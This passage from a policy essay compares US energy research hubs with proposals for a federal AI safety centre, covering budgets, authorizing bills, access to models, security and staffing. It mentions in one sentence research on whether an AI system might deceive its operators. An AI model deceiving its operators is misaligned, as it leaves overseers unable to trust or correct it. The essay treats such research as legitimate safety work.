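The American institute also started without a specific law. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST under President Biden, and the Trump administration gave it its present name in 2025. For fiscal year 2026, the statement accompanying Congress's spending law allowed it "up to $10,000,000" (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*), which sets a maximum but no minimum.

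The Federation of American Scientists put CAISI's budget at about a tenth of the British institute's. That estimate seems to be based on Britain's original £100 million, and the current figure is probably closer to a sixth. CAISI's budget is less than half that of a single energy hub.

CAISI also has little power. It tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Industry sources had told the New York Times that the administration had "sidelined" it. But CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, a day after news broke of a White House plan to vet AI models, so companies still had reasons to deal with it.

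### What would a new centre add?

House appropriators complained in 2009 that the hubs overlapped with three other programmes. A new AI laboratory would have more to overlap with, including CAISI, the British institute, the companies' safety teams and the AI groups at existing national laboratories.

The National AI Laboratory would be a Federally Funded Research and Development Center, the legal form of most national laboratories. Government rules would require the Commerce Department to show that no existing source meets its needs before it could sponsor a new one. The Federation of American Scientists reviewed the main candidates. The Software Engineering Institute works for the military, the Commerce Department's existing centre deals with cybersecurity, and laboratories such as Los Alamos mostly use AI to speed up other science. Companies study some of the right questions, but the government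 needs experts who can act in the public interest.

The last point is the strongest, and it is easier to explain than the difference between a hub and an Energy Frontier Research Center was. It is easy to see why a company should not be the only judge of its own product. But a public body is not automatically independent. CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and it needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their models.

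It is harder to explain why the Commerce Department would need both a larger CAISI and a new laboratory, since staff at both would evaluate models and study how to control them. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that CAISI could coordinate standards and oversee the laboratory, while the laboratory did the large-scale research. This division is reasonable, but the Department of Energy also drew a reasonable line between its centres and hubs, and that did not satisfy House appropriators. Even the modest House grant bill has met the objection, included in congress.wiki's summary, that it might duplicate existing programmes.

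Supporters of a new laboratory would find it harder than the hubs' supporters did to explain why a second institution should exist. Enlarging CAISI would avoid that problem because it wouldn't create one.

### How much should planners settle first?

Chu asked for money before his officials had agreed on where a hub's scientists would work. The plan for CAISI+ is more specific in some ways. It calls for 80–150 technical staff, with 40–60% of all employees doing technical research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would judge its science.

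But the plan doesn't specify a site for the secure facility, and it leaves the "specific milestones and metrics" for Congress to write into law. Its highest estimate of the cost of setting up the centre is almost twice the lowest, and close to the $280 million that Chu wanted for eight hubs. An appropriator would want to know which estimate was right and why.

Members of Congress have already faced this problem. In June 2026 the House science committee considered a bill to make CAISI permanent in law, with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered another to lift a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both, conceding that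 nobody yet knew the right numbers.

More preparation would help, but delay does more harm in AI than it did in energy. The Department of Energy could spend years preparing the Energy Frontier Research Centers because the obstacles to a better battery changed slowly. In AI, a list of research problems can go out of date in a year. The House grant bill would give the National Academy of Sciences one year to consult the public and send Congress a proposal, budget and timeline, which would be slow for AI, though quick for energy research.

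The CAISI+ plan is already behind schedule. Its timetable assumed that work would begin at once and aimed for full operation by early 2027, but as of December 2026 CAISI has neither the money nor the facility.

An AI centre would therefore be harder to plan than the hubs were. Its designers could still settle matters that change slowly, such as who appoints the director, where the secure computers will be, and whether staff may publish. They could leave the research programme open.

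### A law of its own

Like the hubs, both institutes opened without a law specifically authorizing them, so a new centre does not need one to start. The science committee nevertheless voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill. The table compares the bill's figure for one year of CAISI's work with the other amounts under discussion.

| Amount | Source |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress, for 2026 |
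| $20 million | Obernolte's bill, for each year from 2027 to 2032 |
| $28 million | The President's request for 2027 |
| $67–155 million | Running costs in the CAISI+ plan |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment |

The bill would authorize less than the President has requested. House rules treat money above an authorized level as unauthorized, so a law that sets too low a figure could give opponents a new objection. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported a higher amount and promised to work on it. The hubs avoided this problem because their 2018 law did not set an amount.

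A law would matter most for hiring, since it could exempt the centre from civil service rules, as ARPA-E's law did. The National AI Laboratory would avoid those rules because its staff would work for a contractor.

Tying the centre to a larger bill is also a risk. In 2009 the House put the hubs into a climate bill, and the provision failed with the rest of the bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan draft, includes CAISI but would also override many state AI laws, which is a much more contentious idea.

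The present Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Small measures sometimes become law as part of a bill that Congress has to pass. For example, the stopgap funding bill of September 2026 extended an expiring law on sharing information about cyberattacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

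In November, the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* urged the two chambers of the new Congress to form a joint committee to deal with the dangers of AI systems that do AI research. Such a committee might agree on a design for a safety centre more quickly than several separate committees could. The appropriators would still decide how much money the centre got.

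An AI centre has an easier path to authorization than the hubs had. Members of both parties already support a law authorizing one, and the centre can operate while they argue about the details.

### Money every year

CAISI's budget comes from the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, so it competes with space missions, the FBI and university research, not with dams and warheads as the hubs did. The competition still looks similar to what the hubs faced. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the President's request for 2027 would add $17 million for CAISI while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Scientists in the programmes facing cuts have reason to resent CAISI's increase.

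House appropriators offered the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the President had proposed. But they restored all $175 million for a small-manufacturer support programme that he had wanted to end, and added $274.6 million for research projects chosen by members of Congress. Their predecessors had treated hydrogen research in much the same way in 2009. Legislators again found far more money for established programmes and local projects than anyone had requested for the new programme.

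The wider federal budget is little help. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in July the White House's senior science adviser said federal research funding would fall in 2027, even as the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science. That money is for using AI to do science, not for making AI safe.

Several reformers want to protect the centre from yearly funding decisions. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the CAISI+ plan, calls for a guaranteed minimum within NIST's existing budget. The full plan also recommends a separate budget line and a multi-year appropriation. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) goes much further, proposing an independent institution, located away from any political capital, with an endowment that its funders could never take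 back.

An endowment would give an AI centre the kind of security that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute has, but it would be very expensive at the start. A centre that spent 4–5% of its endowment each year would need $2–2.5 billion to support a budget of $100 million. A private donor seems a more likely source than Congress, which refused three-quarters of the much smaller sum Chu requested and rarely gives up control of public money permanently.

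An AI safety centre needs a stable purpose as well as stable funding. Both the British and the American institutes lost the word "safety" from their names within two years of opening. NIST officials justified CAISI's 2027 funding increase partly by its contribution to America's "technological and marketplace dominance", but also mentioned cyber, chemical and biological threats. The solar-fuels hubs similarly survived a change of president by describing the same chemistry as a source of mineral security. A safety centre could do this too, but some of its work, such as research on whether an AI system might deceive its operators, would be harder to redescribe because it does not obviously help anyone to sell AI.

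Yearly funding is therefore at least as serious a problem for an AI centre as it was for the hubs. A five-year promise "subject to Congressional appropriations" would protect the centre no better than it protected the hubs.

### Where the comparison weakens

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concluded that such comparisons can help even when the two cases differ greatly, because it is useful to learn why an old policy would fail in the new case. The hubs differ from an AI safety centre in several ways that affect the centre's design.

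The cost of computing depends largely on what the centre does. Belfield expected in 2024 that training a single leading model would soon cost billions of dollars, and later tens of billions. A hub-sized budget could not cover that. Testing a finished model costs far less. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a secure cluster for this work would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 200,000 in one of xAI's clusters. Whether the centre would have to match the companies' computing power explains most of the gap between the American and European proposals.

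Pay is a bigger obstacle than it was in energy. One critic of the hubs feared that investors would lure away their best scientists after a breakthrough, but an AI centre would struggle even to hire top scientists. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The group hopes that the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results would attract people anyway, since some industry researchers have already taken large pay cuts to work at universities. Chu made a similar argument about weapons laboratories, and it is partly convincing. However, a safety researcher who leaves a company may lose access to its newest models, a problem that battery scientists did not face when they joined a hub.

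Access to companies' models is the most important difference between a hub and a safety centre. A hub could buy its materials or make them, but a safety centre cannot buy a model that a company has not released. If the centre relies on voluntary agreements, a company can withdraw when the results are embarrassing. The CAISI+ plan proposes that the White House study whether existing laws, such as the Defense Production Act, could give the government access for safety tests. Requiring access through a subpoena or a licence condition might help the research more than another $50 million.

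Secrecy then conflicts with recruitment. To study a model fully, researchers need its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The CAISI+ plan therefore includes a facility with no connection to outside networks, secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. IAPS also wants companies' sensitive data to be exempt from freedom of information law. Scientists attracted by the promise of publishing freely might be unable to publish their most interesting results.

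Strict security might not stop important ideas from leaking, either. One of the works Hatz reviewed points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and argues that even security like Los Alamos's would leave rival AI teams close behind.

Finally, AI changes faster than the government can set up a research centre. Recent federally funded research centres took about 18 months to set up after their announcement. For example, the Commerce Department published its first notice about its cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and signed the main contract in September 2014. An energy hub that opened 18 months late would have faced almost the same problem, but the models an AI laboratory was designed to study might be obsolete by the time it opened.

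### One site or many partners?

The energy hubs became consortia because applicants chose their own partners and the necessary expertise was already scattered. Some AI proposals are also loosely worded about location. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, defines a CERN for AI as a single effort that is "possibly physically decentralized". The word "possibly" leaves the choice between one site and several as open as "ideally" did in Chu's testimony.

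The Centre for Future Generations is firmer, because it wants all the researchers in one place and allows only the computers to be elsewhere. Scientists can use a distant computer almost as easily as a near one, and up to five computing centres would let several countries host part of the project without splitting up the research team. But governments that pay for a laboratory usually want jobs for their own scientists too, and a data centre employs few scientists.

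The first argument for a single site is scale. Chatham House notes that CERN's member states pooled their money and expertise to do work that none could have done alone. A single laboratory can also move people quickly from a failing project to a promising one, as managers did at Bell Labs. Security is a further practical reason for an AI centre to have one site, though it did not apply to the hubs. If the most sensitive models are kept in a sealed facility, the people who study them have to go there.

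The main argument for a network is that nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so it makes sense to support many groups with different ideas. Their members can also start immediately without moving, and a network is harder for one government to redirect. *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up*, an essay on organizing AI safety research, explains that some big science is tied to a place for physical reasons. Telescopes need the right weather, and CERN needs a great deal of underground space. Most AI safety research has no comparable need for a particular place. The essay also warns, however, that large projects without a government behind them take a tremendous amount of coordination.

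*A CERN for AI Is a Distraction* rejects the choice. It argues that the main obstacle is a lack of enforcement and political will, so governments should agree on limits by treaty and then create an inspection agency. If that is right, a testing body matters more than a research laboratory of either kind, because inspectors would need the testing body's skills. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop ways to verify such agreements together. Its 2026 report begins from a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

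The hubs' experience gives modest support for combining a small secure site with a large grant programme. Much AI safety research is software, which a scattered team like CASL's can write together, but the people who handle unreleased models would gain more from a shared laboratory. The British institute already comes close to this combination, with its own testing staff and a fund whose grants average about £450,000 a project.
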